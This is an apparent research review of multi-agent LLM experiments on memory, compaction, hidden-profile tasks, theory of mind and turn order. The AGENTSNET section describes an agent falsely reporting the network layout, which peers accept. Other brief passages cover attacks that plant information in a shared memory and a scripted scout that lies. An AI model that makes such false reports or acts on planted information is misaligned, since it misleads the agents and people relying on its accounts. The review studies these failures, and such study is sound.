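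Judging from the logs, earlier turns may do harm in several ways. On programming and mathematics, conversations in which the model first proposed an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the instructions that lead models to answer early and those that don't. Later answers also grew longer, apparently because models kept building on their earlier attempts. Facts from the middle of a conversation had less effect than those at either end. When documents arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the last summary were to documents from turn 8, and 8% to those from turns 2 and 3.

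Translating a document a few sentences at a time did not clearly worsen the result, because the model could finish each part separately. Receiving information in pieces is a bigger problem for a group choosing a supplier, because one late fact can change the whole answer.

The problem persists in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. Some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training can reduce the loss more, as *Found in Conversation* (2026) showed by raising the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on sharded instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching it to hold back its answer in the intermediate turns. The user still revealed the facts one at a time, so much of the original loss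 must have come from how the model handled them.

### Replacing a model's earlier replies

If a model's own early answers mislead it, deleting them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In finished conversations, they kept every user message, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

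Replacing the original replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations. On a smaller set of 264, scores rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context. It is small compared with the losses that Laban and Hayashi measured, perhaps because some of the deleted replies were useful.

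Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions tested. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the conversations were selected for their poor results and each had about six chances to improve, so some would have improved by luck. Still, the findings favour removing particular replies over wiping the whole history.

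### Cutting the record of a game

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues) tested four OpenAI and Google models in a 20-round game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent was a simple program that always defected. At round 14, the harness either left the agent's history alone, deleted the opponent's defections from it, or kept only the last three or last seven rounds.

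In an experiment by Monoli and colleagues, agents did not start cooperating again once the evidence against their opponents was erased. Cooperation fell from 25.6% before round 14 to 20.1% afterwards, and the researchers conclude that erasing the evidence deepened the collapse. Their control group, where the history was left intact, does not support this. Cooperation fell by 5.36 points in that group, by 5.06 with the defections deleted, by 4.37 with three rounds left and by 7.04 with seven.

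The design also makes any effect of forgetting hard to detect. An opponent that always defects looks the same over three rounds as over fourteen, and it defects again right after the deletion. Half of the agents never saw any history, so the harness had nothing to delete from their prompts. Among agents that did see history, cooperation fell by 10.02 points in the control group and by 4.17 when the defections were deleted. This 5.85-point gap may well be chance, because the same two conditions differed by 5.26 points among agents with no history, where the deletion could not have had any effect.

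Comparing agents with and without a history is more informative. Before round 14, agents with a history cooperated in 16.8% of rounds and agents without one in 34.4%. In the control group with a history, all agents cooperated in the opening round, but only 4% cooperated after seeing a single defection.

Half of the agents also wrote reflections on their strategy, which stayed in the prompt after the cut. Their cooperation fell by 8.26 points, compared with 2.65 for the others. Monoli and colleagues take this to mean that an agent's stated reasons can persist after the facts behind them are gone. The idea is plausible, but a similar gap appears in the control group (7.84 against 2.88), where the facts were still in the prompt. A better test would delete the reflections as well. In the valve example, that would mean removing both the wrong price and the messages that call Arden the cheapest.

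### Summaries that change the record

Long-running agents often summarise their accumulated history, which is called *compaction*. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures the damage this can do. It takes runs in which an agent completed a task, compacts the context at an intermediate point, and has the agent continue from there. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, completed 68.5% of the tasks, and the average was 56.7%. All the original runs had succeeded, so compaction seems to have lowered the completion rate considerably, although some runs might also fail on a second attempt with the full context.

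What a summary omits matters more than how much it omits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents' summaries keep material the agents could reread from disk but drop some rules they could not reread. No other form of compaction consistently beat letting the agent summarise its own context, even when the harness first saved the full text to a file. A saved file helps only if the agent realises something is missing and looks for it.

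A shared memory can distort a discussion even without summarising anything. If it holds two conflicting facts and returns only the one it ranks higher, the agents never learn of the conflict. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared this with a memory that passes both facts to the debate. Showing the conflict raised F1 by 0.340 and cut successful attacks with planted information from 22 to 7 out of 122. None of the four other memory mechanisms they tested met its preset threshold. Two, including a filter on what could enter the memory, lowered accuracy once the agents could see the conflicts.

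For the valve buyers, such a memory would return both €9.10 and €9.90 for Arden. The agents would then have to work out that the freight charge explains the difference.

### Plans and status notes in a scratchpad

The experiments so far have removed or altered a record of the past. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from notes they write for themselves. Three agents explore a game world together, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to finish what another has just begun.

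At every step, the harness builds a new prompt containing the rules, what the agent can see, its last eight observations and actions, messages from teammates, and a private scratchpad. On the hardest setting, the researchers removed the scratchpad, communication or reasoning, one at a time. They switched reasoning off for Gemma 4 31B but could only reduce it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward, given separately for tasks that need coordination and for all other tasks ("base").

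| Condition | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No communication | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Less or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Communication mattered most for coordination, but only removing reasoning hurt both models on both measures. Without the scratchpad, Gemini's coordination score fell by 4.4 points, while Gemma's hardly changed. The size of Gemini's drop is uncertain because the 95% interval around its original score runs from 13.5 to 21.5.

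Gemini wrote ordered plans in 68.7% of its scratchpad entries, and Gemma did so in 32.5%. In one entry, Gemini planned to finish a joint task on turn 9, walk west on turn 10 and give wood to a teammate on turn 11, because it expected the teammate to ask for wood on turn 10. Gemma mostly wrote one line with its position, a recent obstacle and its next move. Much of that would be in the next prompt anyway, so losing the note had little effect. But an agent that loses a plan has to work it out again, possibly with a different result, because the harness does not appear to carry its reasoning over to the next step. A changed plan disrupts coordination if a teammate is already acting on the old one.

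This explanation rests on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to tell Gemma to write plans and see whether its score rose. Switching off Gemma's reasoning provides some indirect evidence. The share of its scratchpad entries with words about the future rose from 36.6% to 73.9%, but its coordination score still fell, so planning in the scratchpad did not make up for the lost reasoning.

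Neither model often used the scratchpad to record what had happened earlier, perhaps because the prompt always included the last eight steps. Words such as "tried", "failed" and "earlier" appeared in 9.0% of Gemini's entries and 6.7% of Gemma's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a scratchpad would preserve a correction from an early round of a debate.

### Facts that disappear as a group agrees

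A group can also lose facts without any change to its memory. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to moral dilemmas and news topics into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then let the agents talk for three rounds. After each round, they used a model to check which facts the agents' messages still contained.

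Before the debate, the agents between them stated practically all the important facts. The table shows how many remained in at least one agent's message after round 3 when every agent could read every other agent's response:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

GPT-4.1 did worst on news topics when messages passed along a chain of agents, with about 27% of the facts remaining. The agents' positions also became more alike as facts were lost, but this doesn't show that either change caused the other.

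Wan and colleagues count a fact as lost when the agents stop stating it. But an agent may still have the fact in its prompt and not repeat it, just as people often don't repeat points that nobody disputes. Wan and colleagues' count therefore doesn't distinguish between the three causes of forgetting. Laban and Hayashi isolate unused text, Monoli and colleagues cut text, and *CompAct-Bench* replaces it with a summary. A fact that disappears from a debate could belong to any of these cases, and checking the agents' prompts would show which.

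Their score for individual agents is harder to interpret. It compares the facts assigned to an agent, $X$, with the facts in its message, $Y$:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Suppose an agent starts with four facts, keeps all four and adds four that it learned from others. Its score falls from 1 to 4/8, or 0.5, even though it has forgotten nothing. The group scores in the table avoid this problem because they pool the facts of all agents.

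### When more memory helps

Extra memory is most useful when it holds something the agent needs and cannot recover from the rest of its prompt, such as a plan agreed with a teammate or a freight charge mentioned only once. Recent material can be valuable too. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents whose summaries compress their latest findings so heavily that the agents forget them and have to discover them again.

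Memory helps little when it repeats the prompt, as Gemma's status notes did, or when the agent has the facts but uses them badly. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% from context rot, even when all the relevant information is present. Memory also made no measurable difference in DPBench, a test of coordination between agents. For a group that already has the facts in its context, restating them just before the decision looks more promising than storing more of the discussion.

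More memory can make a discussion worse when much of what it preserves is wrong or has already been said. A model that sees its earlier attempts tends to extend them, and a memory component can make agents repeat one another. Notes that nobody updates also cause problems in long runs. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) found that wrong answers from the previous round could mislead agents that had been right, and that hiding the answers most likely to be wrong improved results. But choosing what to hide is difficult. In the valve discussion, a filter based on the majority view would remove the overseer's correction and keep the three messages in favour of Arden.

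## Experiments on what agents know about each other

The memory experiments removed, shortened or restored text that an agent had already received. An agent can also be wrong about something that never entered its context, such as another agent's edit to a shared file or a fact that the harness gave to only one member of the group. Sometimes the agent could not have avoided the mistake by reasoning. In other cases, another agent has the missing fact and could pass it on.

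### Two situations that look the same

Suppose two agents edit the delivery plan for the valves. The plan sets delivery for 3 March, and agent A has to book a lorry for that day. Just before A's turn, agent B either moves the delivery to 10 March or leaves it unchanged. The harness has not yet put B's latest edit into A's prompt, so A reads "3 March" in both cases.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that no method of reasoning can make A reliably right here. Let $x$ be a possible situation, $\Omega(x)$ the context that the agent receives in it, and $C(x)$ the set of actions that are right in it. A rule that always picks a right action exists only if, for every context $y$, all the situations that produce $y$ have at least one right action in common:

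$$\bigcap_{x:\ \Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

A rule that depends only on $y$ gives the same action in every situation that produces $y$, so that action must be right in all of them. Conversely, if the situations share a right action, the rule can give that action. For A, the right action is "book 3 March" in one situation and "book 10 March" in the other, so no action is right in both.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If A books 3 March with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ when B left the date alone and $1-q$ when B moved it. If both cases are equally likely, A's chance of being right is

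$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. With $k$ look-alike situations that each need a different action, the chances of success add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the chance is $1/k$ or less. Unequal odds change the average but not this worst case. If B leaves the date alone nine times out of ten, A can be right 90% of the time by always booking 3 March, but it is then wrong every time B moves the delivery.

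A can get around the limit if some action is right in both situations, such as booking a lorry for both days. It can also get new information by opening the current plan or asking B. Heng extends the theorem to groups, showing that agents that only exchange messages cannot learn anything that was missing from their combined contexts. Here B's context still contains the edit, so one message to A is enough. If the harness had dropped the edit from B's context too, the two agents could not learn the date by discussing it, however many rounds they took.

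### More reasoning or one more fact

Heng tested this with the model GPT-6 Sol. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared setting, reverted changes and reapplied them, and the model had to name the version in force at the end. Each of the 40 tasks came in two forms, one with the complete log and one with the last event hidden. The hidden event could be any of three operations, each leading to a different answer, so guessing would be right in about 13 of the 40 tasks.

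| Set-up | Correct with the full log | Correct with the last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| Search tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| Search tool that can read any event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

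Most of the low scores follow from the design. The prompt was the same whichever answer was correct, so the model's expected score could not exceed a third, and even the score of 17 is compatible with luck (p = 0.14). Adding a sentence that names the current version is also a weak test, because the sentence contains the answer. The tool that can read any event provides a more informative test, because the model had to look up the hidden event and work out its effect. It succeeded in all 40 tasks. The model also seems to have detected that something was missing, since its stated confidence fell from 1.0 with the full log to between 0.35 and 0.45 without the last event.

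A companion study tested two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 80 new tasks of the same kind. Both got all 80 right when told the current version, but did worse than guessing when the last event was hidden. Guessing would have given about 27 right answers, while Opus got 13 to 21, depending on the set-up, and Haiku got 0 to 6. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that had been in force before the hidden event. An agent that does this will keep working from the old plan whenever the harness fails to deliver an edit.

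In a simulated phone company, GPT-6 Sol changed a customer's account, and the experiment then quietly undid the change. With ordinary policy checks, the agent treated the job as finished and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. With a harness that sent it one notice about the undone change, it made the change again and scored 1.00 in all 15 runs, which shows that it could do the work once it had that information.

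In another of Heng's tests, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 commands. Ordinary teams went over it in all five runs, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the running total cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. No team went over the budget when the harness refused the 21st command, or when it gave the executor a quota of 14 and the verifier one of 6. Each condition had only five runs, but the agents shown the running total had the count in their contexts, so their failure is closer to a responsiveness defect than to a state-perception defect. Each agent may also have failed to allow for the commands the others were about to issue.

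Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, designed both the tests and the harness that did best in them, and had not released the code when the paper appeared. This does not affect the theorem, but the test results need independent replication.

### Hidden profiles

In the tasks with a hidden event, no agent had the decisive fact in its context. In a *hidden profile*, the group's members together have all the facts they need, but the facts they all share favor the wrong option, and each fact that supports the right one is held by a single member. As *Consilience* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985 to study how people pool information. A 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups spent much more of their discussions on facts that everyone had than on facts only one member had.

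*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the method for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate before the rain returns. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot.

| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
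|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven shared facts, among them that West City's hotels are ready, East Town offers shelter, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The river is just below the bridge | ✓ | | | |
| A dam upstream will release water in a minute | | ✓ | | |
| A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | | | ✓ | |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | | | | ✓ |

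The right answer is North Hill, by the driveway. The facts of agents 1 and 2 together rule out the bridge, and those of agents 3 and 4 together rule out the tunnel. Each fact looks unimportant on its own. Agent 1 might take the river level as good news, since the water has not reached the bridge. The harness also doesn't show the agents whether the others have received different information.

Li and colleagues gave this task and two similar ones to groups of four people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Both kinds of group discussed the problem before each member made a final choice. The scores are the share of members who chose correctly.

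| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both people and agents, closing about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because people could chat freely for 15 minutes while the agents were prompted to keep each reply to one or two sentences. An agent with so little space will probably leave out facts that seem minor. The human sample was also small, with 24 groups divided between the two conditions.

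### Groups against one agent with all the facts

Li and colleagues also built a larger test, HiddenBench, with 65 tasks. They designed three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. The filter guarantees a wide gap between the two scores before discussion, at least for GPT-4.1, but a good discussion could still close it.

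The test covered fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7% accuracy. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, below the one-third expected from picking among the three options at random. That was still an improvement on their scores before the discussion, when the misleading shared facts had kept every model between 8.2% and 21.7%.

A smaller 2025 version of the study used nine tasks and six models, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. Discussion improved accuracy in 40.7% of the 54 combinations of task and model, but results varied a lot between tasks. On one evacuation problem, discussion raised accuracy from 3% to 57% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 8% to 53% for o4-mini agents, so these models could sometimes combine the facts.

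Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Most of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, and in between 17% and 36% with each of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option in close to 100% of episodes.

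A majority of four agents means at least three votes. If a tie counts as a failure, four agents choosing between two options by coin toss would succeed in only 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The weaker groups, at 17% to 36%, were therefore roughly at that level or somewhat below it. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from HiddenBench, which counts individual votes and mostly offers three options or more.

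Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. All the Claude models could solve Anthropic's tasks almost perfectly when a single agent had all the information, so solo accuracy doesn't explain why Mythos 5 groups did so much better than the rest.

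### Facts nobody mentions and facts nobody weighs

A group can fail a hidden profile because a member never mentions a fact that only it knows, or because the others give that fact too little weight when it comes up. If agent 2 says nothing about the dam, the other three have a state-perception defect that they cannot repair by reasoning more about the bridge. If agent 2 mentions the dam and the others still choose West City, they have a responsiveness defect. They might, for example, consider the matter settled or defer to a member they think is an expert.

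Even a modest tendency to leave facts out can make a group fail. The instructions for the tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote required every separately held fact to be necessary for the answer. If each of four agents mentions its fact 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four facts come out in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of discussions. With eight agents and eight such facts, the figure is 6%. This might partly explain why Li and colleagues found that results got worse as groups grew.

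Li and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to facts that no agent mentions. They report that agents can combine facts once someone shares them, but don't ask what others might know and haven't yet mentioned. A simple structured communication protocol substantially improved results across model families, which is consistent with this explanation.

Anthropic mentions both problems in a comparison with human groups, but doesn't count how often each occurred. We therefore can't tell from Mythos 5's 85% success rate whether its agents are better at speaking up or at listening. Counting should be fairly easy, because in a hidden profile, unlike an ordinary transcript, the researcher knows which agent had which fact and can search the messages for it. If all the decisive facts appear and the group still chooses wrongly, the researcher can check whether those facts were still in the prompts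 when the agents voted.

The 2025 version of HiddenBench also tested whether a more combative tone would help. GPT-4.1 agents received one of five instructions, ranging from seeking consensus to opposing every claim. Individual accuracy rose from 17.8% with the most cooperative instruction to 33.9% with the most hostile one. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that confrontation improves critical reasoning. However, 33.9% is about what agents would get by choosing among three options at random, and no hostile group reached a correct majority, which four agents voting at random would do about 11% of the time. The hostile agents may have just spread their votes across the options, which raises average accuracy when most of the group would otherwise agree on a wrong one.

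### Networks in which agents see only their neighbours

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in networks where each could exchange messages only with its neighbours, whereas in a hidden profile every agent can read the whole discussion. The agents took their turns simultaneously, and after a fixed number of rounds each had to answer a question about its own role.

There were five tasks. In *colouring*, neighbours must join different groups. In *consensus*, all agents must name the same value, 0 or 1. In *leader election*, exactly one agent must answer that it is the leader. In *matching*, neighbours form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours. In *vertex cover*, the agents choose coordinators so that every pair of neighbours includes at least one coordinator, and every coordinator has a neighbour who isn't a coordinator. The table gives the share of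 runs solved by four of the ten models, in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Model | Colouring | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Vertex cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 99% | 89% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 100% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 92% | 92% | 33% | 27% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | 67% | 38% | 30% | 13% | 34% |

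Agents can score highly in consensus without tracking one another well. Copies of one model often make the same arbitrary choice, as Anthropic saw when agents in its software experiments picked identical names for their work. Such agents could agree on 1 without much discussion. In colouring, by contrast, neighbours fail if they make the same choice.

The scoring is also strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole network. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 62% of colouring runs, even though 96% of neighbouring pairs ended up in different groups. Larger networks are more likely to contain a mistake, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing with 100 agents. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The transcripts are more useful, because they show examples of agents misjudging each other's plans and situations.

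**Strategies that an agent keeps to itself.** In a colouring task with eight o4-mini agents, Henry planned in its private reasoning that agents would pick priority numbers and then choose their groups in the order those numbers set, but it sent its neighbours only the number 42 and a request for their own. One neighbour, Kyle, guessed the scheme and chose 7. By the last round, Henry had collected almost all the numbers and was reasoning about an "agreed" rule that some of the others had never adopted. Two agents chose groups by assuming what their neighbours would do, and three ended up in groups other than the ones they had announced. Grötschla and colleagues also found agents that followed their own strategy without mentioning it.

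**Agreement that comes too late.** Other groups settled on a common strategy with too few rounds left to carry it out. Simultaneous turns make this more likely because a proposal needs one round to arrive and a reply needs another. With eight agents, the colouring task had only five rounds. Two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, Samuel and Tyler, discussed the problem after their messages crossed and several neighbours moved to the same group at once.

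**False reports that others accept.** Four o4-mini agents had to choose coordinators in a network where every agent was linked to every other. Three of them had worked out this structure and planned for everyone except Danielle to be a coordinator. In the last round the fourth agent, Jeremy, wrote that the network was a star, with Jeremy at the centre and no links between the others. Douglas and Stephen believed this and gave up their roles as coordinators. Danielle noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator, which left the links between the other three uncovered.

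Douglas already had enough information to reject Jeremy's report. The harness lists each agent's neighbours in that agent's prompt, so Douglas's prompt named Stephen and Danielle, and Douglas had also been exchanging messages with them. Douglas had a responsiveness defect as well as a wrong picture of the network.

Reports that were true when sent can also become false. In a matching task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents Kyle and Dorothy told each other in round 2 that they were pairing with someone else. Both plans fell through. Neither messaged the other again, and both finished alone, each still treating the other's old message as current.

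Agents sometimes track their neighbours well. In a colouring task, an agent named Kayla noticed that two neighbouring agents both planned to join Group 4 and warned them without being asked. Grötschla and colleagues selected this example from four models' transcripts and don't report how often agents behaved this way.

In Anthropic's experiment on false reports, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about things it couldn't see. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent received no warning that any of them might be unreliable. With higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

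Anthropic warns that simply making agents more sceptical would reduce their trust in a liar, but also in a lone member who has the decisive fact. That seems right if agents are just told to be sceptical in general. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so better judgement about particular reports can apparently help with both problems.

### Missing information or poor models of other minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend *theory of mind*. If agents mainly lack information, developers can fix the problem in the harness, but if they lack theory of mind, better message delivery won't be enough and developers may have to train them to think about their partners.

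Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to find out how many real failures are of the first kind. They started with traces from the MAST dataset whose labels indicated misalignment between agents. For each one, they tried to write a question about what the other agent knew and what the acting agent should therefore have done. A trace qualified only if it met four conditions:

1. Another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge.
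2. The acting agent failed to take it into account.
3. The trace had enough evidence to identify a better action.
4. The researchers could write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

Of 242 traces, 39 (16%) qualified. Ishfaq and Melo had excluded another 258 traces from the AG2 mathematics system because its second "agent" only ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. Including them lowers the share to about 8%. Other runs failed because of how the harness was built. In ChatDev, for example, the framework inserted a setting that called for a graphical interface, so the agents seemed to ignore a user's request for a command-line program.

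These figures are evidence against treating every case of misalignment as a failure to understand another agent. They don't show that missing information caused the rest, since many of the rejected traces consisted of repeated prompts or endless loops of questions and answers. The share of traces that qualified also depended heavily on the model. In the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 traces from GPT-4o qualified, compared with none of 86 from the older CodeLlama. Weak models may fail in more basic ways before their understanding of a partner matters.

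Some of the 39 cases are open to doubt. In one, a coding agent writes a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only the hour, and a testing agent doesn't check the format. Ishfaq and Melo count this as a failure to account for the coder's mistaken belief, but a tester who knew the format could have caught the error without considering what the coder believed. Two people agreed on 17 of 18 traces in a trial of the method, but eight of those were the easily recognised AG2 cases.

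ToMAS also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions. The training hardly changed the parameters, and the model passed the same 2 of 28 test items as before. Ishfaq and Melo acknowledge that this result doesn't show whether such training could work.

The best support for the view that agents fail because they lack information comes from experiments that supply the information and change nothing else. Heng's agents solved every task once they could read the hidden event, and the phone-company agent repaired its work after a single notice. In the hidden profiles, most models did well when one agent had all the facts. HiddenBench agents also hadn't been told that the others might have different facts. People in a meeting would often guess this from one another's jobs, but four agents with the same role description have little reason to.

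The evidence that agents model other minds poorly comes partly from Mythos 5, whose groups reached about 85% on tasks where groups of other Claude models reached 36% or less. The facts were spread across the members in every group, so the difference must lie in what the agents did with them. Ishfaq and Melo also cite work in which models scored above 80% on questions about a shared environment but below 40% on questions about a partner's knowledge. In another study they cite, models could state what a partner believed but solved none of the hardest tasks that required acting on that belief.

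Agents can sometimes do well in a hidden profile without modeling other minds, though. An agent that lists every fact it has in its first message gives the others what they need without having to consider what they know, and a harness can require such a list. This may be why a simple protocol helped in HiddenBench. That protocol would not have helped Kyle and Dorothy, who each had an accurate message from the other. To recover, at least one of them had to consider that the other's plan might have failed just as its own had. A harness could have solved this too, by requiring every agent to report its current status before the final answer.

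In a hidden profile task, researchers can distinguish between these explanations by telling the agents in every prompt that each has facts the others lack. If the agents then volunteer those facts and ask for more, they were already able to reason about each other and only needed a reason to do so. If they still repeat the facts they all have, the problem lies in how the model uses what it knows about the other agents.

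## Experiments on prompts, turn order and response to peers

Agents can fail even when every fact they need is in their contexts. Whether they fail depends partly on who acts first, what role the prompt assigns and how the harness presents the other agents' opinions. Coded transcripts give mixed evidence on these design choices. Clearer role descriptions helped one of the systems that Cemri and colleagues repaired, but explicit roles had no detectable effect in Pitre and colleagues' debates. Experiments that change one choice at a time give clearer evidence.

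### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested turn order with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat and puts both down afterwards. At each step it can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If all five take the left fork at once, each has one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*.

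The table gives the results for simultaneous and sequential turns without communication. Meal counts are totals for all agents over 30 steps, calculated from the published per-step rates.

| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential | Meals, simultaneous | Meals, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 13.1 | 3.4 |
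| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which hurts them here as it did in the colouring tasks. Agents that choose at random seldom all reach in the same direction, and they deadlocked less often than any of the models, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance, since each condition had only 20 or 30 episodes. Sequential turns break the symmetry because the second agent can see what the first one took.

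Claude and Grok deadlocked with sequential turns for a different reason. Claude's agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's. In the deadlocked runs, no agent ever held two forks or released one.

The zeros in the sequential column are less impressive given how little the agents ate. Even the five GPT-5.2 agents together averaged only 3.5 meals, too few for each to eat once. Hasan and BusiReddyGari state that an episode also counts as a deadlock if it ends before every agent has eaten enough, but they can't have applied that rule to these runs. They also write in one place that every agent acts in each sequential step, and in another that only one does. If the second description is right, each agent had only six actions in an episode, which would explain why there were so few meals.

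### Announcing a plan before acting

The agents can also tell one another what they intend to do before they act simultaneously. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 86.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 0%, and five rounds to 5%. After three rounds, agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time.

One round of messages may be too few because all the agents announce plans from the same information. Five agents can all announce the left fork, discover the clash and have no chance to revise. A simpler explanation is that, with a single round, agents may have read their neighbours' messages only after those neighbours had acted. The paper describes the messages as coming first, but its template for the action step asks for a message and an action in the same reply, and only the conditions with several rounds have a separate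 template for discussion.

Remembering earlier steps did not help. Gemini's agents deadlocked in 90% of episodes without memory, 85% with a record of the last three steps and 90% with a record of the last five. The two figures with memory come from 20 episodes each, with 95% intervals of 64% to 95% and 70% to 97%, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. But memory is of little use in this task, because if all five agents take the left fork in the first step, they are deadlocked before they have anything to remember.

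A rule in the prompt worked as well as three rounds of talk and needed no extra model calls. Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the agents and told even-numbered ones to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This makes deadlock impossible if every agent follows the rule. In a deadlock, each agent holds one fork, so if one agent holds its right fork, the neighbour on that side must also hold its own right fork, and so on around the table. All the agents would then hold forks on the same side, which the rule prevents. Gemini's agents followed the rule in all 20 episodes and ate 22 meals in each.

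Another prompt told the agents to predict what their neighbours would do, and deadlock fell to 5%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari treat this prompt as an instruction to reason about other minds. But it also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, so part of the benefit may come from that advice.

Increasing the number of agents from five to ten reduced Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. According to the paper, this is because a larger table has more possible arrangements, of which the deadlocked one is only one. That would explain the result if the agents chose at random, but ten agents that all reach left deadlock just as surely as five, so the cause is still unclear.

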